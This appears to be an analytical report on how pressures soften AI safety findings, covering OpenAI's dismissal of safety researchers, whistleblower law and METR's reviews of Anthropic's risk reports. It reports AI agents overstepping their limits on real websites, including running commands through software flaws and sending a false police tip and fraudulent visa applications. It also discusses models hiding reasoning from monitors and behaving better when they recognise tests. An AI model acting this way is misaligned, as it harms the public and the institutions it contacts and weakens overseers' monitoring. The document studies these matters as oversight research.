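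The critics were warning of a danger, not reporting that anyone had already altered a finding. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to strengthen the centre and give it more money, which complicates the idea that the government was simply doing the industry a favour. Still, the centre has an awkward role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and it works through voluntary agreements, so its staff have to keep both the companies and the White House willing to work with them.

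### The price of admitting an incident

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken what it called unintended actions on real websites, including some government sites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how the models submitted forms they shouldn't have, got around restrictions on public data and used basic software flaws to run commands. One sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide, and another sent the State Department 20 visa applications.

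These two incidents did little damage. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), and the State Department said it had processed none of the applications. The official reaction was still severe. The White House's Super Intelligence Force referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Engadget covered the disclosure under the headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026).

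Anthropic's phrase "unintended actions" sounds much milder than "fraudulent use" or an attempted break-in. Companies that expect others to use the harsher words have a reason to choose mild ones or say nothing. Their risk of getting caught may be small. The false tip, for example, was already in a spam folder, and quite likely nobody would have connected it with Anthropic if the company had not investigated.

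When exposure is this unlikely, hiding an incident can do a company less harm on average than admitting it, just as a softened report can do an evaluator less harm than a blunt one. Compulsory reporting could change this by making concealment riskier, but Curi and colleagues note that the statement didn't specify penalties or means of enforcement.

Much of the anger was about delay, which could encourage companies to report sooner. The Force said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Fortune reported that Philadelphia's police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the police on October 7. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic knew what had happened. Criticising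 Anthropic for that delay is reasonable if it leads companies to monitor their models better, but a company could also avoid such criticism by not searching its old records.

Anthropic was disclosing its own incidents, so the case doesn't show an outside evaluator softening its findings. Evaluators could still be affected indirectly, because a company that expects a hostile reaction has more reason to restrict what they examine or publish. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar worry about the effect of their own report.

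Organisations other than the company sometimes want details left out too. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, and said some of them had asked not to be named.

### When anger makes evaluators bolder

Public anger can strengthen evaluators, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. The attack led to the September pledges to let in embedded evaluators, though anger was probably not the only cause, since Amodei also cited the speed of AI progress. That month OpenAI also proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases.

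The campaign against effective altruism doesn't seem to have made the public less receptive to bad news about AI either. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. Curi and colleagues observed that companies had also been posting more often about misbehaving models in the weeks before Anthropic's October disclosure. An evaluator with an alarming result now has many readers who will take it seriously, and a company that refuses to give evaluators access has more to explain.

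The same anger could also lead evaluators to overstate their findings. Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and an evaluator facing that criticism could try to disprove it with a harsh report. The Heron team might write that the model "can shut down hospitals" when it had only broken into a copy of one network that nobody was defending. That would overstate the evidence, just as "some emerging capability" understates it. As with ridicule, this effect is plausible but undocumented.

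Some critics would be dissatisfied with a report whether it was mild or alarming. Bass accuses METR of protecting Anthropic, which a mild report on the company would seem to confirm. He also accuses METR of belonging to a network that profits from fear of AI, which an alarming report would seem to confirm. METR therefore has little to gain from adjusting its findings to please him.

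## What happens to company staff who report unwelcome safety results?

Safety staff inside an AI company usually know about a problem before any outside evaluator does, but the company pays them, decides what they can publish and can fire them. Managers can hold back a result by editing the paper, moving its author, cutting the test short or dismissing someone. The best-documented case of such editing happened at Google in 2020. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 has drawn more attention, but the company has not said exactly what the researchers did, so it is unclear whether they were punished for their safety work.

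### What an employee has to lose

An employee who reports an unwelcome result can lose a salary, a large holding of shares and the chance to continue the work, whereas an outside evaluator that offends one company can still test another company's models. Suppose Heron's developer ran the two-day trials itself. The engineer in charge has the worrying result, but her manager wants only the two-hour trials in the release document. She will receive shares worth $1.5 million over the next two years if she stays, and she can feel that pressure without anyone mentioning the shares. Bad publicity could also reduce their value.

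Unlike an outside evaluator with editorial control, an employee can't publish an unwelcome safety result without the company's approval. The result belongs to her employer, and her contract forbids her to disclose it. If she leaves on bad terms, the company can tell reporters that she mishandled sensitive information, and she may be unable to respond without revealing more of it.

Employees have one advantage, since they can often get a problem fixed without publishing anything. If an engineer persuades her manager to delay a model until its safeguards improve, the public is safer but hears nothing about it. Newspapers mostly report the cases where this failed, so internal safety work probably looks less effective from outside than it is.

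### Editing and blocking research

AI companies commonly review research before their staff publish it, because a paper could reveal a trade secret, help an attacker or be wrong. The same review lets a company tone down an unwelcome paper, and outsiders can rarely tell, because they see only the final text.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". A senior manager had told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". An earlier draft, which Reuters obtained, had warned that these systems could spread disinformation, produce unfair results and contribute to political polarisation. The published version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The paper did not test a dangerous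 model, and both versions may have had little data behind them. But the change in wording is documented, which is not true of most complaints about publication review.

In December 2020, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Managers had told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions for staying, which Google treated as a resignation. Gebru called the departure a dismissal. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had not left enough time for review. The paper was still published in March 2021.

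Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, later tightened its own rules on publishing research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff found it harder to publish work that helped competitors or made Google's Gemini models look worse than rivals. According to one account, DeepMind also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks such papers and said it publishes them once the affected company has had time to fix the flaw.

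Several people have made similar complaints about OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Fortune also reported that Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left that October, wrote in a farewell post that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. Brundage had shown Altman a draft of the post, which suggests that OpenAI at least tolerated criticism from departing staff.

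The same complaint arose in 2025 over OpenAI's research on AI's economic effects. According to Windows Central's summary of a *Wired* report, at least two researchers had recently left, concerned that the company was guarded about findings that showed AI in a bad light. One was Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR. In his farewell message, he told colleagues that the team was moving away from real research and toward "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI."

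Jason Kwon, who also defended OpenAI's subpoenas, responded in an internal memo. He argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world has to take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them. OpenAI also said that it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. Neither reply addresses whether the company held back a particular study. But Cunningham and the others have not produced such a study, so there is no draft to compare with a final version, as there was at Google. A forecast of job losses also differs from a test for dangerous behaviour, and lobbyists may care more about the forecast.

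Lawyers can shape research before there is anything to publish, including by steering researchers away from questions that might produce unwelcome findings. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* described documents that current and former Meta staff had given to Congress. The staff alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. They also said that, after an earlier leak of internal studies, the lawyers had advised researchers to avoid certain sensitive questions or to work under legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court. Meta called this a false story built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That figure gives little information about which studies Meta turned down or how researchers worded the ones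 it approved.

### Moved staff and missing time

A company can also weaken the group that produces unwelcome results without changing the results themselves. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. In 2024 it broke up the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and reassigned Aleksander Mądry from leading its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. A former senior employee told Obsolete, in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that for a time Mądry had been the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all". OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and dissolved Preparedness later that year.

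OpenAI said it was integrating the Superalignment group's work more deeply across its research, and it described the end of the mission alignment team as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. There is a reasonable case for spreading safety staff across teams, because people who work alongside the engineers building a model can influence it earlier than a separate department that sees it just before release. But a tester on a product team may report to the manager whose launch a bad result would delay. And if separate groups test for hacking, biological risks and deception, nobody may be responsible for saying that the model as a whole is too dangerous to release. There is no evidence that OpenAI made any of these changes in response to a specific result.

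Elon Musk has defended a stronger version of the same idea at his company, xAI. After anonymous former employees told *The Verge* in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" there, Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and dismissed safety departments as a way to calm outsiders. The former employees may have grievances, but Musk hardly contradicted their description.

Cutting testing time is simpler, since the unwelcome result may then never be produced. In 2024 OpenAI sped through safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns, according to *Washington Post* reporting described by Press Herald (2024). OpenAI replied, "We didn’t cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been stressful. Both accounts could be true if the company ran every planned test but staff had little time to follow up on what they found.

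*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 29 letter from twenty House Democrats. Citing *The New York Times*, the letter says that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied on August 31 to an earlier letter about the incidents.

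Around the time of the October letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the records. Replaying a known breach is an easier test than a live one because the developers know what to look for, but the result suggests that the two employees had found a gap worth closing. If the letter's account is right, this is one of the clearest cases of staff reporting an unwelcome safety result and managers setting it aside without needing to alter it.

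### The agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper then revealed the terms in *Vox*.

Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to shares. OpenAI stopped using the terms, told former employees that it would not take back shares they had earned, and released them from their non-disparagement agreements unless these were mutual. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained. Later in 2024, OpenAI published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some departure agreements. It said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone who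 wanted to raise safety concerns.

Former employees can therefore say that a company is careless, but often can't give the evidence. That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The agreements may explain why, but readers can't tell whether an employee is legally barred from giving details or has none to give.

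### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's response to the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the outside investigators' contact at OpenAI. Both also studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Balesni had earlier helped found Apollo Research. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up.

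They give different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason, given only verbally and without examples, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.
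- Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing any and calls the dismissals "pretextual".
- Wang says the reason was that she had read an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

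On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni together addressed OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. They also wrote that Balesni had been negotiating with other companies to preserve monitorability, that board members and executives knew about this, and that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. The three said they had also heard a rumour that they had passed on a memo meant for the board, but that OpenAI had never raised this accusation with them.

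OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An internal memo from a research leader praised their work and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But OpenAI did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken and how the company protects staff who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

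A *Wall Street Journal* story on October 23, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), described the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside inspection. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs. It had reason to worry about leaks because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

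The use of disappearing messages doesn't settle whether the researchers leaked secrets, since many security-conscious people use them by habit and so do leakers. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what the missing messages said. The public doesn't know whether anyone shared a model design, which rule that would have broken, or whether OpenAI had ignored the same conduct in other employees. No independent body has published an examination of the evidence.

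The two accounts could both be partly right. If a new model design makes reasoning harder to monitor, its details are both a trade secret and a safety problem. A researcher trying to organise an agreement against such designs would want to discuss them with outside experts, and a company could see that discussion as a leak. The three say they stayed within the limits. So the dispute is about where those limits were, and the researchers say OpenAI was still working them out that summer.

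Speaking publicly about safety was probably not enough to get someone dismissed, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition for pacing, according to the researchers' letter. The dismissals also came about a month after METR published its report on Hugging Face, and none of the three says that OpenAI asked them to change a finding. The case is weak evidence that the company suppressed a particular result, and stronger evidence that close contact with outside evaluators can endanger an employee's career, at least when the rules are unclear.

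That could soften later findings, because evaluators rely partly on what employees tell them. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak and work as they used to, and Wang wrote that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". They are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff or a count of their contacts with evaluators before and after the dismissals. But whether or not the dismissals were fair, seeing three well-known colleagues lose their jobs for reasons that nobody outside management knows exactly is enough to make employees more careful.

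They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed its agreement with METR in November. They had also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. The November pilots partly do this, with their lists of approved staff and rules for informal conversations. Employees now have a better idea of what is allowed, but most may do much less than Korbak thought his job required.

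The House Democrats asked OpenAI to answer eleven sets of questions by November 13. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else who raised concerns or talked to safety groups. Constantin reports that they also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

### Other disputed departures

In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI cited the memo when it dismissed him. Mowshowitz retold this account in *OpenAI #8*. The official reason was that Aschenbrenner had shared a planning document with outside researchers. OpenAI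 denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her case involved a product decision, and no one has identified a test result connected to it.

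Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell in February 2021 looks much more like the cases of Korbak and Balesni. Mitchell, who co-led the ethics team with Gebru, had searched her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said that she had moved confidential documents out of the company and broken its code of conduct. Employees who want to prove a complaint usually need documents, and collecting them often breaks a rule. A company can then have both a genuine violation to punish and a strong wish to remove the person, and it is very hard to show which one it acted on.

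In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at xAI, posted a personal ranking of AI models for programming that placed the company's unreleased Grok 3 below several OpenAI models. De Kraker said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because it considered the mention of Grok 3 a leak, although Musk had already talked about the model in public. He resigned. The ranking was an opinion about usefulness, so the incident is only weak evidence of how xAI handles danger.

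In December 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model it used. He then published an open letter, which he says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and Microsoft soon blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. Microsoft did not dismiss him, but his complaints worked only after he took them outside the company. Testing the product was never his job, and someone whose bonus depended on its launch might well have stopped after being referred to OpenAI.

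### Reviewers, boards and hotlines

Some companies now assign staff to challenge their safety work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team looks for faults in the company's safety methods and in its arguments about risk. In 2025 Anthropic published the team's review alongside its first report on the risk of sabotage by a model, which covered Claude Opus 4. The team supported the report's overall conclusion with some reservations. Because raising doubts is their job, these reviewers may be less likely to seem difficult than an engineer who objects alone. Publishing their review also makes it harder for managers to forget an objection.

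The reviewers still work for Anthropic and would presumably gain if its shares rose. The company decides how much time they get, whether to act on their advice and how much of the review to publish. Their independence is easiest to judge when they disagree with the report on something important and Anthropic publishes the disagreement in full. Agreement is harder to interpret, since the reviewers might have been convinced by the report or simply share its authors' assumptions.

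A board can overrule managers if it finds out in time. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a 2024 letter to Altman from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan. OpenAI has since created its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. But the committee depends on staff and managers to tell it about problems, and Aschenbrenner's account of his warning may discourage them from writing to the board.

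Anonymous hotlines lower that risk, and OpenAI has one. They work best for problems that many people could have noticed. If only four people had access to Heron's two-day trials, any anonymous report about the trials must have come from one of them, and the manager probably knows which of them complained last week. In 2024, Senator Schatz's office pointed out in a letter that OpenAI required its suppliers to offer reporting channels and forbid retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. OpenAI now promises both in its published policy. It is hard for outsiders to check whether the company keeps its promise not to retaliate, because a company can always give another reason for a dismissal.

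### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that an employer has broken the law, but a company may get a dangerous test result without breaking any law. California and the European Union have partly closed this gap, and members of Congress have proposed a federal law.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Where they can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
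| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower rules, which cover the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
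| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, legal violations and failures to deal with serious dangers | Supervisors, federal agencies and Congress |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The engineer who ran Heron's trials might struggle to show that a break-in at one hospital qualifies. She could have a better case about the release document, because SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban is the part of the law that comes closest to covering softened findings. If the missing trials made the document misleading about catastrophic risk, the law would protect her for reporting it.

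The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. In a case like Korbak's, the company would have to say what the employee had done.

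California's SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among those to whom staff can report with protection. An engineer would be protected when telling the attorney general about the two-day trials, but probably not when mentioning them informally to METR. The EU rules can protect a public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, and the European AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The EU protections would do little for most safety researchers at the leading American companies, who work in California. The federal proposal covers more people and more kinds of danger than SB 53, and would stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to waive these rights. It also mainly covers reports to officials and supervisors, so it would not clearly protect everyday conversations with an evaluator.

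## Have evaluators published unwelcome findings in spite of these pressures?

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's safety arguments in public since October 2025, and Anthropic has kept inviting it back. An evaluator can therefore depend on a company for access and still publish criticism the company would probably rather it left out. But most of the criticism concerned Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, and METR usually agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Outsiders also see only the evaluations that companies allowed and that ended in a published report, so these cases can't show how often evaluators hold back.

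### Agreement with reservations

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of company risk reports, all of them Anthropic's. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed, but its main objection was to the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought training might have made hiding a bad aim almost instinctive, so the model would never need to reason about it in writing.

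METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, since a penalised model might keep those intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report, making its account less reassuring before either organisation had published anything.

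METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, METR had two major disagreements with the argument. It said that the model might have recognised that Anthropic's tests were artificial and behaved better as a result, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do alone. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

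Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had faults, and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. METR wrote that this made it slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. This suggests that METR was not simply looking for reassurance, since an evaluator that favored its client could easily have recorded only the first reaction.

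### The two versions of the May review

METR's next review, published in May 2026, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy for its models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

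METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with this survey. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who estimated 40% would have given the same answer as one who estimated 0.1%. The question's label also referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and afterwards wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR warned that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result toward low risk. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

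METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and the fact that for months nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. The two judgments are compatible, and METR put both in its summary.

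Anthropic planned to correct its report in response, so METR wrote an updated review that took the expected corrections into account and published it with the original.

| Point | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold | Significant issue: one of the 16 never answered the question directly | METR dropped the issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the count |
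| Anthropic's description of the survey question | Minor issue: it left out the word "modest", which slightly overstated the result | METR dropped the issue because it expected Anthropic to add the word |
| Design and size of the survey | Several significant and minor issues | No change |
| Does the report adequately support its conclusion? | No | No |
| Is the risk very low? | Yes, because of outside evidence | Yes, because of outside evidence |

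The two changes look like corrections. METR dropped each criticism because Anthropic was going to fix the fault behind it, and four significant and three minor issues remained. The updated version is still more favorable to Anthropic, because in it METR reports no issues with how the company presented its evidence. Someone who read only that version might not learn that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a reassuring one. METR recommended that readers use the original, which reviewed the report as Anthropic first submitted it. METR (2026) had given the same advice about the two versions of its March review.

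The "original" was not METR's first draft, so comparing the published texts wouldn't show whether METR had toned anything down earlier. METR had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and it shared the two final versions on April 27. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. It had allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

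### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic could still veto the next review, which covered the risk of models pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic again redacted nothing and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not affect their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Two days later, METR also reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents.

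In November, METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

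The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but was milder than what Anthropic had told METR, because it left out the doubt. By the definition used here, that is a softened finding, though the company did the softening and the evaluator exposed it. Anthropic did not dispute the general picture. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them.

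METR's companion assessment also reached a general audience. Scripps News ran an Associated Press story the same day, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which led with the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic redacted nothing from the May and October reviews, when it had a veto, but removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, where METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. This is most likely because the earlier reviews mostly dealt with arguments that Anthropic had already made public or was about to, while the November assessment drew on training metrics and test scores for unreleased models. A company will want to keep more of an evaluator's evidence secret when the evaluator has deeper access.

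METR does not seem to have lost access over the May criticism. Anthropic began sharing the material for the November assessment on August 12, before Amodei's September pledge, and gave it employee-like access in October. Anthropic may have decided that a tough reviewer made its reports more believable. This is only one case, and another company might have switched to a less critical evaluator.

### What the published cases leave out

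METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous. In its October 2025 review and its March and updated May reviews, it graded 36 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with 28, mostly agreed with six and was uncertain about two. It never marked a claim "disagree", and it never used its most serious label for a fault, which would have meant rejecting the report's main conclusion. That may well be because Anthropic's main conclusions were right. But it is easier to call a company's argument weak while agreeing that the company is safe than to say it is unsafe, and these reviews can't show whether METR would say that as readily.

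The published record also depends on which companies let evaluators in. Suppose five of ten developers have a serious hidden problem, and four of the five sound companies admit an evaluator but only one of the five troubled ones does. Evaluators who report everything they find will then report a problem at one in five of the companies they evaluate, although half the industry has one. If the troubled company uses a right of silent exit, the public will see only four clean reports and get a much too favourable picture, even though nobody has softened a finding.

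The same selection could make the most open company look like the worst. METR's five reviews contain dozens of criticisms of Anthropic's reports. A company that never asked for a review has no such criticisms on record, so someone comparing public records might think it was safer.

Nobody knows how strong this selection is. It isn't absolute, because OpenAI asked for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack when it had a great deal to lose. But the public already knew about the attack by then, and inviting investigators does a company less harm once the bad news is out. Better evidence would come from companies that found a problem privately and then had to decide whether to let an outsider see it.

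Selection also affects which parts of a company's work outsiders review. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and says it lacks expertise in such weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests. It also revised its past rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons to a less reassuring one. It was reasonable for METR not to review those sections, but its generally favourable verdicts therefore do not cover an area where Anthropic had been too optimistic.

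Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. If the Trust chose what outsiders reviewed, it would be harder to argue that the company had picked a favourable subject.

### How to detect a softened finding

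Readers can't tell from a finished report alone whether someone softened it, so a test has to compare the report with something the pressure affected less or not at all.

Evaluators have compared drafts with final texts more than they have tried any other comparison. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems and that some of the remaining issues were new. It also said that the company's publication review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. That is plausible, but METR did not publish the earlier version, so readers can't check what happened to each issue. In March, METR marked the places where private information from Anthropic had led it to downgrade or drop a criticism. By May, readers could compare two full texts. The differences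 between them are consistent with honest correction, but the two texts cover only the final stage of drafting.

Someone with permission to read both the private and public versions of a report could list every finding in the private version, grade how unwelcome each one is to the company, and check which ones appear in the public version. Suppose the private report has six reassuring findings and six worrying ones, and the public report keeps five of the reassuring findings but only two of the worrying ones. Confidentiality alone probably wouldn't explain the difference, unless the worrying findings contained more secrets. The grader would therefore also have to judge how confidential each finding was.

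METR tested Anthropic in this way when it compared the company's two August reports, but nobody seems to have published a similar test of an evaluator. The material for one exists, because METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report. Congress could obtain such documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says lawmakers should want to see METR's full November report.

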